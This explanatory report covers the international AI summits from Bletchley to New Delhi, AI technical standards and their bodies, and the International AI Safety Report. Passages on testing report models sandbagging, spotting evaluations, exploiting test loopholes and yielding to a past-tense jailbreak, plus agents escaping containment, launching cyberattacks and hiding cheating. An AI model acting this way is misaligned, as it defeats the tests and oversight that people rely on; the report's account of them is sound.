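# International AI Summits and the Making of AI Standards, with the UK AI Standards Hub

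## What summits and standards each do

Governments have met at a series of international AI summits since November 2023, when the United Kingdom hosted the first at Bletchley Park. Ministers or heads of government attend, along with invited companies and researchers. The meetings last a day or two and usually end with a declaration of shared political aims a few pages long. Separately, and starting some years earlier, committees of engineers, lawyers and officials have been writing technical standards for AI, which set out how an organisation should build, test or manage an AI system. A committee usually takes years to write a standard, and an auditor can often check a company against it.

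### What a technical standard is

A sheet of A4 paper measures 210 by 297 millimetres because an international standard, ISO 216, sets that size. Paper mills follow the standard, though no treaty obliges them to, because other firms make printers, folders and envelopes to fit it.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) give the formal definition of a standard in *ISO and IEC recommended practices for standardization by national bodies* (2019). A standard is a document, based on consensus and approved by a recognised body, that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use. Consensus means general agreement without sustained opposition on important points, but not necessarily unanimity. The recognised body is a standards body, an organisation that runs the process of writing and approving standards.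 Using a standard is voluntary unless a law or contract cites it.

The best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation manages the AI it builds or uses. India adopted it without changes, so the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) has the same text. Clause 6.1.4 requires an organisation to define a process for assessing how its AI systems could affect individuals, groups and societies. The assessment has to cover deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse. The organisation has to record the result and consider it in its wider risk assessment. It does not have to publish the result, and it decides which outsiders may see it. It also decides which risks are acceptable.

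People often use "standard" loosely for other things, including principles and laws. A principle, such as "AI systems should be fair", states an aim but gives no way of checking it. A law differs in that a state can enforce it. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes hard law, which legislatures pass and executives adopt, from soft law, which includes standards, certifications, codes of conduct and principles. On that view, a standard is more detailed than a principle but has no more legal force. Standards are often more detailed than laws, too. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) points out that a statute such as the EU AI Act may require a fairness assessment without specifying the methods, benchmarks or tools for doing one.

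A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. It produces a score but doesn't set a passing score. A standard can prescribe how to run the test, what to report, or what score to reach. A company policy is written by the company's own management, which can change it at short notice. AI developers' safety frameworks are published company policies that state which model capabilities the developer treats as dangerous and what it will do when they appear. A standard can require a company to have a policy without dictating its full contents. For example, Clause 5.2 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires top management to write an AI policy that suits the organisation's purpose and commits it to meeting applicable requirements and to continual improvement.

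### Kinds of AI standard

Terminology standards come first in practice, because committees cannot write requirements about things they have not defined. The main one for AI is ISO/IEC 22989, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022). Readers need it to apply ISO/IEC 42001, which takes most of its vocabulary from 22989.

A management system standard sets requirements for how an organisation runs its processes, not for how a product performs. ISO/IEC 42001 is the AI example, and the catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023) describes it as the first of its kind in the world. The method is Plan-Do-Check-Act, familiar from quality management, in which an organisation sets a policy, carries it out, audits the results and corrects what went wrong. BSI's *A quick introduction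 to management system standards* explains that such standards let organisations set their own goals.

According to ISO's *What's the difference between A 'Type A' and 'Type B' MSS?*, an outside auditor can certify an organisation only against a document that contains requirements (Type A), not one that contains only guidance (Type B). ISO/IEC 42001 is Type A, but a planned companion on societal concerns and ethical considerations is Type B, so no company will be able to be certified against the companion. A 42001 certificate is good evidence that a company follows certain procedures, but rather weak evidence about any particular model.

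Test-method standards specify how to measure. ISO/IEC's *Performance measurement for AI classification, regression, clustering and recommendation tasks*, still a draft, covers models that sort items into classes, predict quantities, group similar items or make recommendations. It will replace a 2022 technical specification that covered only classification. The draft does not cover open-ended text generation, which is what chatbots do. Other test methods are narrower. For example, Agarwal and Nene list IEEE 3129-2023, which covers the robustness of image recognition services.

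Product requirements state what a system, or the people responsible for it, must achieve. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), numbered EN 304 223, has thirteen principles that run from design to disposal, each divided into numbered provisions. In these provisions, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Principle 9, for example, calls for appropriate testing and evaluation. Under it, developers *shall* make sure that every model they release has been tested as part of a security assessment, and they *should* use independent security testers, so a developer that relies on its own staff can still conform. The categories overlap, because some of the standard's provisions concern staff training and have little to do with the product.

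Interface protocols define how two pieces of software exchange messages. The Model Context Protocol, which the AI company Anthropic rather than a formal standards body published in November 2024, specifies how an AI application connects to outside tools and data. The incentive to follow it is similar to that for A4 paper, because a tool that does not support the protocol will not work with applications that depend on it.

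### The bodies that write them

In most of the formal bodies, each country is represented by one member organisation. The UK's is BSI, the British Standards Institution. ISO and IEC work jointly on AI in a committee called SC 42. Each participating national body has a mirror committee at home that follows this work and decides the country's comments and vote. A European counterpart, JTC 21, has written AI standards for CEN and CENELEC since 2021.

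Formal membership of the standards bodies is wide. IEC's *Participation and engagement* reports 89 member countries and 78 affiliates, which take part on more limited terms. The International Telecommunication Union has 194 member states, and its members also include more than 1,000 companies, universities and other organisations. It is the only UN agency that admits private companies as members.

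| Body | Members | Public or private | What it issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO | One national standards body per country | Private association, though some members are state agencies | International Standards, technical specifications, guides |
| IEC | National committees | Private association; committees may be public, private or mixed | International Standards for electrical and electronic technology, and joint ones with ISO |
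| ITU | States, plus companies, universities and others | Public (UN agency) | Recommendations |
| CEN | National standards bodies in Europe | Private non-profit association | European Standards (EN) |
| CENELEC | National electrotechnical committees in Europe | Private non-profit association | European Standards for electrical technology |
| ETSI | Companies, public bodies and research organisations, which join directly | Private non-profit association | European Standards, technical specifications, reports |
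| IEEE | Individual engineers and, for standards work, companies too | Private professional association | IEEE standards |
| NIST | None: it is a US government agency | Public | Voluntary frameworks, guidelines, measurement methods |
| BSI | UK companies, other organisations and individuals | Private, under a royal charter | British Standards, and UK editions of international and European ones |

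The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) does not fit neatly among these organizations. Agarwal and Nene class its AI Risk Management Framework as a standard, and many companies use it as one. But NIST is a government agency, and it issued the framework on its own authority after consulting the public, without a vote by a committee of members.

### Industry-led and multi-stakeholder

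A standards committee can easily be both multi-stakeholder and industry-led. Both labels are very common in official writing about standards, which sometimes treats them as opposites. A process is multi-stakeholder if it is open to companies, governments, researchers, consumers, unions and civil society, whatever their actual share of the influence. It is industry-led if companies supply most of the people, drafts and money.

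The written rules favour openness. The ISO/IEC guide for national bodies sorts participants into seven categories: industry and commerce, government, consumers, labour, academic and research bodies, organisations that apply standards (such as testing and certification firms), and non-governmental organisations. No one category should dominate, and national bodies should encourage groups that might otherwise be missing, including small firms. These are recommendations, and the guide also allows that some categories will be irrelevant to some projects, so a missing category is not in itself a breach.

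Companies pay their engineers to attend standards meetings because they have products at stake, while a consumer group or a union has to find the money and expertise to take part. Wikipedia's article *International Electrotechnical Commission* gives an undated figure of about 90% for the share of people preparing IEC standards who work in industry. That figure covers plugs and turbines as well as software, so the share on AI committees may differ, but it shows how heavily industry can be represented in a body with open rules. A seat on a committee also doesn't come with a veto. Under the guide, if a committee's leaders cannot resolve sustained opposition without unsettling the rest of the agreement, they record the objection and proceed, and the objector may appeal.

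The ITU is both multi-stakeholder and led by governments. Companies and civil society groups join its technical discussions as equals, but CADE's *International Telecommunication Union* notes that only member states may vote on certain matters. AI summits are much the same, in that companies and researchers are invited but governments decide what the declaration will contain.

### What a summit declaration is in law

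A summit declaration is a political text that legally binds nobody. A treaty is binding because states intend it to be. They write obligations into it and usually ratify it at home, after which other parties can hold them to it. States that join a declaration deliberately avoid being bound. They use "affirm" and "resolve" where a treaty would use "shall", no parliament has to approve the text, and no court can enforce it.

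Governments have good reasons to want a non-binding summit declaration. Officials can finish one in months, and a new summit can replace it when the technology changes. Countries that would never accept a common treaty can endorse the same declaration, as the United States and China did at Bletchley. Companies can make promises alongside it, whereas they could not be parties to a treaty. But a government can abandon its commitments without legal consequences. The remaining pressure is reputational, and it depends on somebody remembering the promise and asking about it later. Wording that suits dozens of governments also tends to be too general for an engineer to test a product against.

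### From aim to force

Put side by side, the strengths of the two processes suggest a division of labour:

1. Summits set aims, for instance that developers should test powerful models for dangerous abilities before release.
2. Scientists and AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks, work out how to measure those abilities.
3. Standards committees turn aims and measurements into requirements.
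4. Laws, or buyers through their contracts, give the requirements force.

National programmes such as the UK AI Standards Hub work mainly around the third step. The Hub is a partnership of the Alan Turing Institute, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) and BSI, and does not issue its own standards. NPL's *The AI Standards Hub* describes a service that tracks standards, trains people to use or help write them, brings those people together and does research.

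This four-step chain is a hypothesis, and any link could be missing or out of order. Agarwal and Nene propose a different sequence: laws and policies, then standards, assessment procedures, tools and metrics, and finally certification. Their sequence has no separate place for summits, and it puts measurement tools after standards instead of before them. When they applied it to AI incident reporting, they found that most jurisdictions lacked a legal mandate, a standard taxonomy, systematic procedures and certification.

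If summits influence standards, there should be evidence, such as a committee that starts work after a request made at a summit, a clause that reuses summit wording, or a published method that includes an institute's test. The two foundational AI standards came too early for a summit to have prompted them. ISO/IEC 22989 was published in July 2022, sixteen months before the Bletchley summit, and ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023, only one month after it. Later standards could still show this influence.

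ETSI's security standard is a better test, because its drafters finished it in December 2025, after three summits. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* traces it to a UK government code of practice and to guidelines from the British and American cyber security agencies. The standard also lists 25 informative references, which readers may find useful but need not follow. These include a code of conduct from the G7 group of rich democracies and OpenAI's 2023 safety framework, but no declarations from the AI summits.

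## How an AI summit is run, and what each one agreed

The AI summit series has no founding charter and no permanent staff. The host government decides the theme, the guest list and most of the agenda, and the next host starts largely afresh. Each declaration is therefore a fair guide to what the host wanted and what the other governments would accept.

### From invitation to signature

The host first chooses a theme. Britain chose the safety of frontier models, the general-purpose models that were among the most capable at the time. France widened the programme to jobs, culture and innovation. India organised its summit around seven "chakras", or pillars, ranging from energy efficiency to workers' skills. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) observed in their memo *The Future of the AI Summit Series* that each summit's focus had largely followed the host's national priorities. They wrote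 it for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford, after a workshop with people who had organised the earlier summits.

The host also decides whom to invite. The UK invited 27 other countries and the EU to a ministers' day at Bletchley, and a smaller group to a leaders' session the next day. South Korea and the UK ran the Seoul summit together in the same format, but held the leaders' session by video. The Paris and New Delhi summits were far larger. Indian officials expected 250,000 people at the New Delhi conference and trade fair, according to Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026).

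Officials then negotiate a text, often under a "sherpa", a leader's personal representative. Before the Paris summit, a working group on AI governance also met for seven months to map where its members agreed. The members included 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society bodies, according to the group's co-chairs, Singh and Verdier, in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*.

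There may be very little left to decide by the time ministers arrive at a summit. EU governments received a draft of the New Delhi text, the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), on 10 February 2026, about a week before the summit. The draft has blanks for the number and names of the signatories, but the rest matches the final declaration apart from a few corrections of spelling and grammar. Ministers could still choose whether to sign.

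Each government follows its own procedure for deciding whether to sign. The EU's member states voted in writing on 5 and 6 February 2025, and all agreed that the European Commission should endorse the Paris statement for the Union, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025). Italy attached a reservation saying that it did not yet have enough details about the "Public Interest AI Platform" announced in the statement and would decide later whether to join. Officials circulated a version of the statement the day after the vote ended, and the only change they flagged was a small one to the title (Council of the European Union, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, 2025).

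The choice of the next host is informal too. Switzerland announced in June 2025 that it planned to hold a summit in 2027. In January 2026 the Swiss government reported that it had prepared the event in close contact with India and had secured the funding, with a final decision due in New Delhi. President Guy Parmelin announced there on 19 February that Geneva would host the summit. The United Arab Emirates will host the next one in 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026).

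Hosts of consecutive summits help each other. The UK co-chaired the Seoul summit, and India co-chaired the Paris summit a year before holding its own. But no office keeps the records from one summit to the next, and nobody is responsible for checking whether governments did what they agreed at the previous one.

### The four declarations compared

| | Bletchley Park | Seoul | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
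| Date | 1–2 November 2023 | 21–22 May 2024 | 10–11 February 2025 | 18–19 February 2026 |
| Main aim | Understand and reduce the risks of frontier AI | Safety, innovation and inclusivity together | AI in the public interest; narrower digital divides | Wider access to AI; growth and social good |
| Wording on risk | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Names specific dangerous capabilities; plans thresholds for severe risk | One mention, about information integrity | None |
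| Wording on standards | None | One promise to promote international standards | "Policy standards" only | None |
| Signatories | 28 countries and the EU | Leaders: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers: 27 countries and the EU | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission on the first list | 89 countries, the EU and a UN agency, after late additions |
| Notable absences | None among those represented | China | United States, United Kingdom | Nigeria and Türkiye, which had signed at Bletchley |

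The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) is mostly about danger, and uses the word "risk" more than a dozen times. The signatories singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology, and said harm could come from people misusing models on purpose or from developers losing control of their models. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop policies in each country to deal with them. The declaration does not mention technical standards. The closest it comes is a call for evaluation metrics and safety-testing tools, which a standards committee would need before it could write a test method.

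Six months later in Seoul, governments came closer to agreeing on something engineers could use. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) contains three texts: a leaders' declaration, an annex on the science of AI safety, and a longer statement by ministers. The ministers said a model could pose severe risks if it was able to give meaningful help to non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, or to evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks would become severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. Companies also made promises at Seoul, called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and governments welcomed an interim version of what became the International AI Safety Report.

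In the Paris statement, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), the signatories commended the work of Bletchley and Seoul on safety, then turned to access to AI, its effect on jobs, its energy use, and market concentration. They welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency and proposed a network of observatories on work. The statement contains no thresholds. The word "risks" appears once, and "standards" appears only in the phrase "policy standards", which the signatories did not define and which probably has little to do with ISO or IEC.

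The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank in Washington, found that the New Delhi declaration uses neither "risk" nor "safety". The full text, which the Embassy of India in Belgrade posted as *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), confirms this. The word "standard" is also missing, while "voluntary" appears ten times. In the section on "secure and trusted AI", the signatories agreed that understanding "potential security aspects" remains important. CEPA pointed out that the section's remedies are voluntary measures, technical tools and shared guidance.

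The signatories in New Delhi also used weaker verbs. They mostly "take note of" or "recognize" new initiatives, such as a charter on access to AI resources and a shared collection of tools and benchmarks called the Trusted AI Commons. A government can take note of an initiative without joining or funding it. A separate set of voluntary commitments from the summit is a bit more practical. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* describes one in which companies and governments agreed to work on datasets and benchmarks for testing AI in under-represented languages. A standards committee could eventually draw on such work.

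The only promise about international technical standards in any of these declarations is part of one sentence in the Seoul annex, in which the leaders of ten countries and the EU said they intended to "promote the development and adoption of international standards". They named no standards body, subject or date.

### Counting the signatories

News reports give several different totals for the same summit, mostly because they count different things.

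The official Bletchley list has 29 entries: 28 countries and the EU. Velasco and colleagues also give 28, but they count guests, so their figure includes the EU and leaves out the UK. New Zealand joined the declaration in October 2024, bringing the number of countries to 29.

Leaders and ministers signed different texts at Seoul, which makes the summit easy to misreport. China, Brazil and Ireland had all signed at Bletchley. China signed neither Seoul text, and Brazil and Ireland are missing from the ministers' list, which adds Mexico and New Zealand. Velasco and colleagues describe the Seoul participants as the same 28 as at Bletchley, which cannot be quite right given those two additions.

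The number of signatories is least clear for the Paris summit. The list on the Canadian prime minister's site has 60 entries, comprising 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit* gives 61 countries and regional blocs, and HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives 64 signatories. Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) has 73 numbered entries, including the OECD, a European consumer organisation and the AI company Hugging Face, but it lists Estonia twice and omits Cambodia. For governments, the safest figure is 58 countries plus the two regional bodies, though a few may have joined later.

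Sources give different counts of the New Delhi Declaration's signatories, but the figures can be reconciled. India's IT minister announced 88 signatories on 21 February 2026, which Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) breaks down as 86 countries and two international organisations. Construction World's *More Countries Join New Delhi Declaration On AI Impact* (2026) reports that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined afterwards, bringing the total to 91. The embassy's list has 89 entries because it includes Bangladesh but not the other two. The organisations are the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. CEPA's "91 countries" should therefore be 89 countries and two organisations.

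### Why the US and the UK refused in Paris

The two governments that had done most to start the series with a focus on safety were missing from the Paris list. So were Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye, which had also signed at Bletchley, though their absence attracted much less notice.

CSIS, a Washington think tank, stressed that the American and British reasons for not signing were very different. Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris that "excessive regulation" would deter innovation and risk-taking, DW (2025) reported. He also warned other governments against working with China, which did sign. A British spokesperson said that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance". CEPA adds a complaint that it did too little on security.

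The US and the UK both signed the New Delhi declaration a year later. This was consistent for the US, since the declaration places no obligations on companies. The UK's decision is harder to explain, because its stated objection to the Paris statement also applies to the New Delhi declaration, which is no clearer about global governance and has only a few general sentences on security. Perhaps the UK did not want to stay out of a text that the US had accepted.

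### Plans for Geneva

The fifth summit will take place at the Palexpo conference centre in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. According to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), its theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and its two priorities are AI as a source of prosperity for all and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. The second priority brings safety back into the official language. Neither priority refers to frontier models or technical standards, but the Swiss have deliberately left the framework open to new developments.

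The Swiss government has put Fabiola Gianotti in charge of coordination. She ran CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, from 2016 to 2025, which gave her long experience of getting many governments to fund and agree on technical work. The preparatory events, called "Road to Geneva", are open to governments, companies, researchers and civil society. The main event should cost about 6 million Swiss francs. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) promises that sponsors' money will not influence the agenda or the political outcomes.

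### Rival forums

When the UK called the first summit, no other meeting brought governments together specifically to discuss the most capable AI models. By 2026, several other meetings were competing with the summits for ministers' time.

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance is the broadest. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, at the conference centre that will host the 2027 summit. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first international AI forum to seat all 193 UN member states alongside companies, researchers and civil society. All 193 had the right to take part, but CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026) reports delegations from 163 countries, nearly twice as many as signed in New Delhi. It also reports more than 60 ministers and over 3,000 participants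 in total.

The UN has also supplied some of what the summits lack. According to the United Nations (2026), the Dialogue has a joint secretariat staffed by the Secretary-General's office, the ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital technology office. A 40-member scientific panel presented a preliminary report at the first session, but its co-chairs declined to make policy recommendations because they feared politicising the evidence.

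Before the session, the organisers ran six months of consultations and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help for countries that lack the skills, computing power and institutions to use or govern AI. Most other groups put safety first. Tanner and colleagues also summarise a private discussion among policy experts, some of whom found the Dialogue abstract and its future unclear. The General Assembly has so far provided for only one more session, in New York in May 2027, a month before the Geneva summit.

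The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, wants more than any AI summit has attempted. At the July meeting he set out four priorities: safety, red lines, capacity and transparency (IISD, 2026). Tanner and colleagues record that he also called there for a global system to govern AI and for controls on autonomous weapons. He called again for a global framework in November 2026. Guterres has no power to make governments act on these proposals, and the US sent only a working-level official to speak at the July Dialogue.

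China is building a separate institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which will have members and a headquarters, unlike the summit series. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and a year later 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish it. It will be provisionally based there. Chinese officials present it as a way for countries to develop their own AI with China's help. In the experts' discussion, speakers noted that no Western country and few African ones had signed, and they saw it as more show than clear commitment.

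The United States has its own grouping, Pax Silica, which focuses on supply chains for chips and minerals and had 24 signatories by the end of June 2026. Several of the experts worried that Pax Silica and the Chinese organisation would together push other countries to pick a side. The summits have one clear advantage here, which is that the US, China and Russia all signed the New Delhi declaration, though it commits them to very little.

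### Did a longer guest list crowd out safety?

As the New Delhi summit opened, Chatham House, a London think tank, argued that it was too crowded to advance international governance. Safety and security had once defined the agenda but now had to compete with plans to spread AI faster. When dozens of governments have to agree on a text, the easiest way to keep them all on board is to remove whatever any of them dislikes. The UN consultation supports part of this argument, because it found that governments as a group care more about capacity-building than safety.

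The best evidence is what happened to the Seoul thresholds. In May 2024, ministers from 27 countries planned to have proposals for the thresholds ready before the Paris summit. More than twice as many countries signed the Paris statement in February 2025, but it does not mention the thresholds.

The hosts' priorities and the US position changed along with the number of signatories. France and India chose broader themes before anyone had signed anything, and both had industries to promote. France used its summit to announce more than €109 billion in planned AI investment. Even a small meeting of leading AI powers in February 2025 would have had to include the US, whose vice president had come to argue against regulation, so I doubt it would have agreed on strict thresholds. Seoul had almost as many signatories as Bletchley but produced more specific wording on risk. The larger number of signatories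 probably explains some of the lost safety content, but I think the choices of the hosts and the US mattered more.

Defenders of a broad summit reply that a small group has no right to decide for everyone else. Guterres made this case in a speech published by the United Nations, warning that power over AI "sits in the hands of a few" while most developing countries are left out. The argument is also practical, because a government that had no say in a safety test has little reason to require it at home, and AI models cross borders easily.

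A long list of signatories is not enough if they have agreed to almost nothing. What a summit agrees also depends on who the extra participants are. In the UN consultation, most groups other than governments ranked safety first, so a summit that gave them more influence might well have produced a stronger text on safety. The New Delhi summit moved in the opposite direction, if the critics cited by Chatham House were right that it sidelined civil society.

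Chatham House suggests working out solutions in smaller expert or regional meetings and taking them to the large summits once they have support. It concedes that small meetings can reproduce the same imbalances of power, since someone still has to choose the experts.

### Proposals for reform

The Oxford Martin memo of January 2025 is the most detailed plan for changing the series. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, July 2026) reviewed what had happened since. Participation had grown and the hosts were known through 2028, which partly meets the memo's recommendation of two years' notice. The series still relied on informal structures, agendas set by the host and an improvised secretariat. The review again argued for most of the original plan.

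Its central idea is to split the summit into two tracks. A core group would negotiate the governance of the most advanced AI, with the leading AI companies present, possibly as observers. A second track, open to many more countries, would discuss how AI can serve the public. A text on dangerous capabilities would then no longer need the approval of some 90 governments, and countries outside the core group would still have a reason to attend.

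Deciding who gets into the first track is difficult. The 2025 memo suggests criteria such as a country's AI capabilities, expert talent and regulation, and gives a possible list of 15 countries and the EU. The list includes China and India but no country in Africa or Latin America, although Kenya already belonged to the international network of AI safety institutes. Two of the memo's 30 authors worked at Google DeepMind, one of the companies that would presumably gain a place. A smaller group would also not have removed the American objections of 2025.

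A permanent secretariat would be a more modest change. Velasco and colleagues favour a small core team that stays on from summit to summit and works alongside the host's own staff. It could keep records and track commitments. In Paris, such a team would have had the job of asking what had become of the Seoul thresholds, and governments would have had to answer or openly decline. Securing funding and finding an organisation that everyone trusts to house the team would not be simple. The OECD, for instance, has the experience, but China is not a member.

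The third proposal is for ministers and technical staff to meet between the annual summits. They would review new scientific results, check progress on earlier promises and prepare the next text. The case for this has become stronger since 2025, because the gap between the New Delhi and Geneva summits will be sixteen months, long enough for several generations of models to appear. These meetings would also be a natural place to hand test methods over to standards committees, though that is not in the memo.

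The memo also proposes that the core countries set the first track's agenda through a multi-year roadmap, with the past, present and next hosts working together. But hosts would keep the final say over what their own summit produces, so a government with little interest in frontier safety could still set aside what the first track had prepared.

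## The scientific report and the testing network that summits set up

Two projects from the early summits have continued while the hosts and themes changed. The governments at Bletchley asked for a shared scientific report on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. Six months later, in the annex to the Seoul declaration, ten countries and the EU agreed that their publicly funded AI safety institutes should work together. The report gathers evidence about what models can do, and the institutes try to work out how to measure this. A standards committee needs both the evidence and a way to measure before it can include a test in a requirement.

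### How the International AI Safety Report is written

The report reviews existing research and contains no new experiments. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. According to IISD, the UK government commissioned the second edition. Most of the secretariat is based in the UK AI Security Institute. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist in Montreal, chairs the report.

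According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a team of more than 30 people wrote the text, and outside specialists read early drafts. A combined draft then went to a panel of experts nominated by governments and international bodies, senior scientific advisers, and reviewers from companies and civil society. The company reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which all sell the models the report discusses. The writers considered the comments and used them "where appropriate".

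Nobody outside the writing team had a veto over the report. By contrast, member governments of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change approve its summaries line by line, and standards committees work by consensus. Governments gave technical feedback on the report through their nominees but did not endorse it, so they had no need to attach reservations, as Italy did to the Paris statement.

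Bengio and colleagues describe disagreements within the text of the report. On jobs, for example, they present the views of economists who expect new work to replace what AI takes over and of those who expect lower employment and wages. They give four scenarios for progress up to 2030, from stagnation to acceleration, without choosing one. A disclaimer adds that the text may not reflect the views of the chair, any contributor or any supporting government. Readers can see that experts disagree but cannot easily tell which country's nominee objected to what.

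The country panel's published list has 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. It includes China but not the United States, where most of the leading models come from. American researchers helped write and review the report, but the US government has less reason than the panel's members to treat the findings as partly its own.

The *International AI Safety Report* makes no policy recommendations. Its stated aim is to bring the evidence together for policymakers. It describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may adopt useless or harmful rules, and governments that wait may leave people exposed. Science cannot settle which of those mistakes is worse. There is probably also a diplomatic reason to avoid recommendations, since countries with opposed policies can all nominate someone to a panel that makes none. Bengio gives his own advice separately, as in *Professor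 Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* of September 2026, where he called for urgent action.

### What it found about testing

The 2026 edition's most important finding for standards is that a model's results in tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous it will be afterwards. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evaluation gap".

Many benchmarks do not measure what their names suggest. A model can often use a shortcut to answer a multiple-choice question, which raises its score without showing the skill being tested. Good scores can also hide bad behaviour. In one study, researchers tuned language models to sound warm and empathetic, and the tuned models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable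 versions. Testers also cannot anticipate every input. Some models that refused a harmful request complied when a user put it in the past tense.

Bengio and colleagues found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests. Some models have deliberately underperformed in experiments. A standard that fixed a detailed test procedure for several years would be especially vulnerable to such behaviour, because models could learn what the test looks like.

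The evidence in the report stops before December 2025, and some of it soon became outdated. The report says AI agents could reliably finish programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, but by late 2026 they were often finishing tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. It also judged that current systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control permanently. In his September speech, Bengio described agents that had broken out of their individual containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide cheating. Those incidents do not show a permanent loss of control, but they are much closer to it than the February report would lead a reader to expect.

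Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that one report a year was too slow, and they began to issue shorter Key Updates. PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025) dates the first to 15 October 2025 and the second, on safeguards and risk management, to late November. Both came before the 2026 edition, so neither covers what has happened since.

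### The UN's scientific panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which reported to the UN's July Dialogue, has a similar job. The General Assembly created it in 2025. Its members come from every region and serve in a personal capacity, according to UN News (2026), and its role is scientific, not regulatory. The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and the United Nations expects the first comprehensive report in 2027.

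| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Bletchley summit, 2023 | UN General Assembly, 2025 |
| Leadership | Yoshua Bengio | Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa |
| Experts | Over 30 writers, advised by nominees of 29 countries and three international bodies | 40 members |
| Scope | Emerging risks from the most capable general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and effects of AI across seven domains |
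| Latest edition | February 2026 | July 2026 (preliminary) |
| Policy recommendations | None | None |

Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists the seven domains, which run from the science of AI to the economy, human rights, culture and child safety. The International AI Safety Report used to cover more of these topics. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition, partly to avoid repeating the UN's work, and dropped topics such as bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. The two reports now overlap mostly on security, reliability and risk management.

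Both bodies call themselves independent, but their ties to governments leave room for doubt. The General Assembly appointed the UN panel's members from names that Secretary-General Guterres put forward, so governments voted on who would advise them. A government that opposes Guterres's plans for global AI governance could suspect him of picking scientists likely to support those plans. The panel's co-chairs have reduced that risk by declining to recommend policies, though Bengio's own speech to the Security Council will not have reassured a suspicious government. The International AI Safety Report depends on one government, which commissions it and employs much of its secretariat.

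Two reports with different sponsors could strengthen each other. A government might dismiss one as a British project or the other as a UN project, but it would have trouble dismissing both when they agreed. However, Bengio leads both, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between groups with separate leaders. It would help if the UN panel's chapters on risk had a lead author with no role in the other report.

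The division of labour between the summit report and the UN panel makes sense as long as it lasts. The summit report covers the testing of frontier models in more depth, which is what a standards committee needs. The UN panel reaches governments that have never attended a summit. Mila, Bengio's research institute in Quebec, notes that the panel's next annual report will go to the Dialogue's second session. The panel can also respond between reports, as it did in September 2026 when it warned about agents that had got past safeguards during a security test (International Business Times UK, *UN-Backed AI Panel Warns Safeguards Are 'Unravelling' After Agents Bypassed Test Controls*, 2026).

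### How the institutes formed a network

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute around the time of the Bletchley summit, and other governments soon followed. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published its founding mission statement in San Francisco six months after the Seoul summit. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India are not members. Some members are represented by purpose-built institutes and others by offices within existing bodies.

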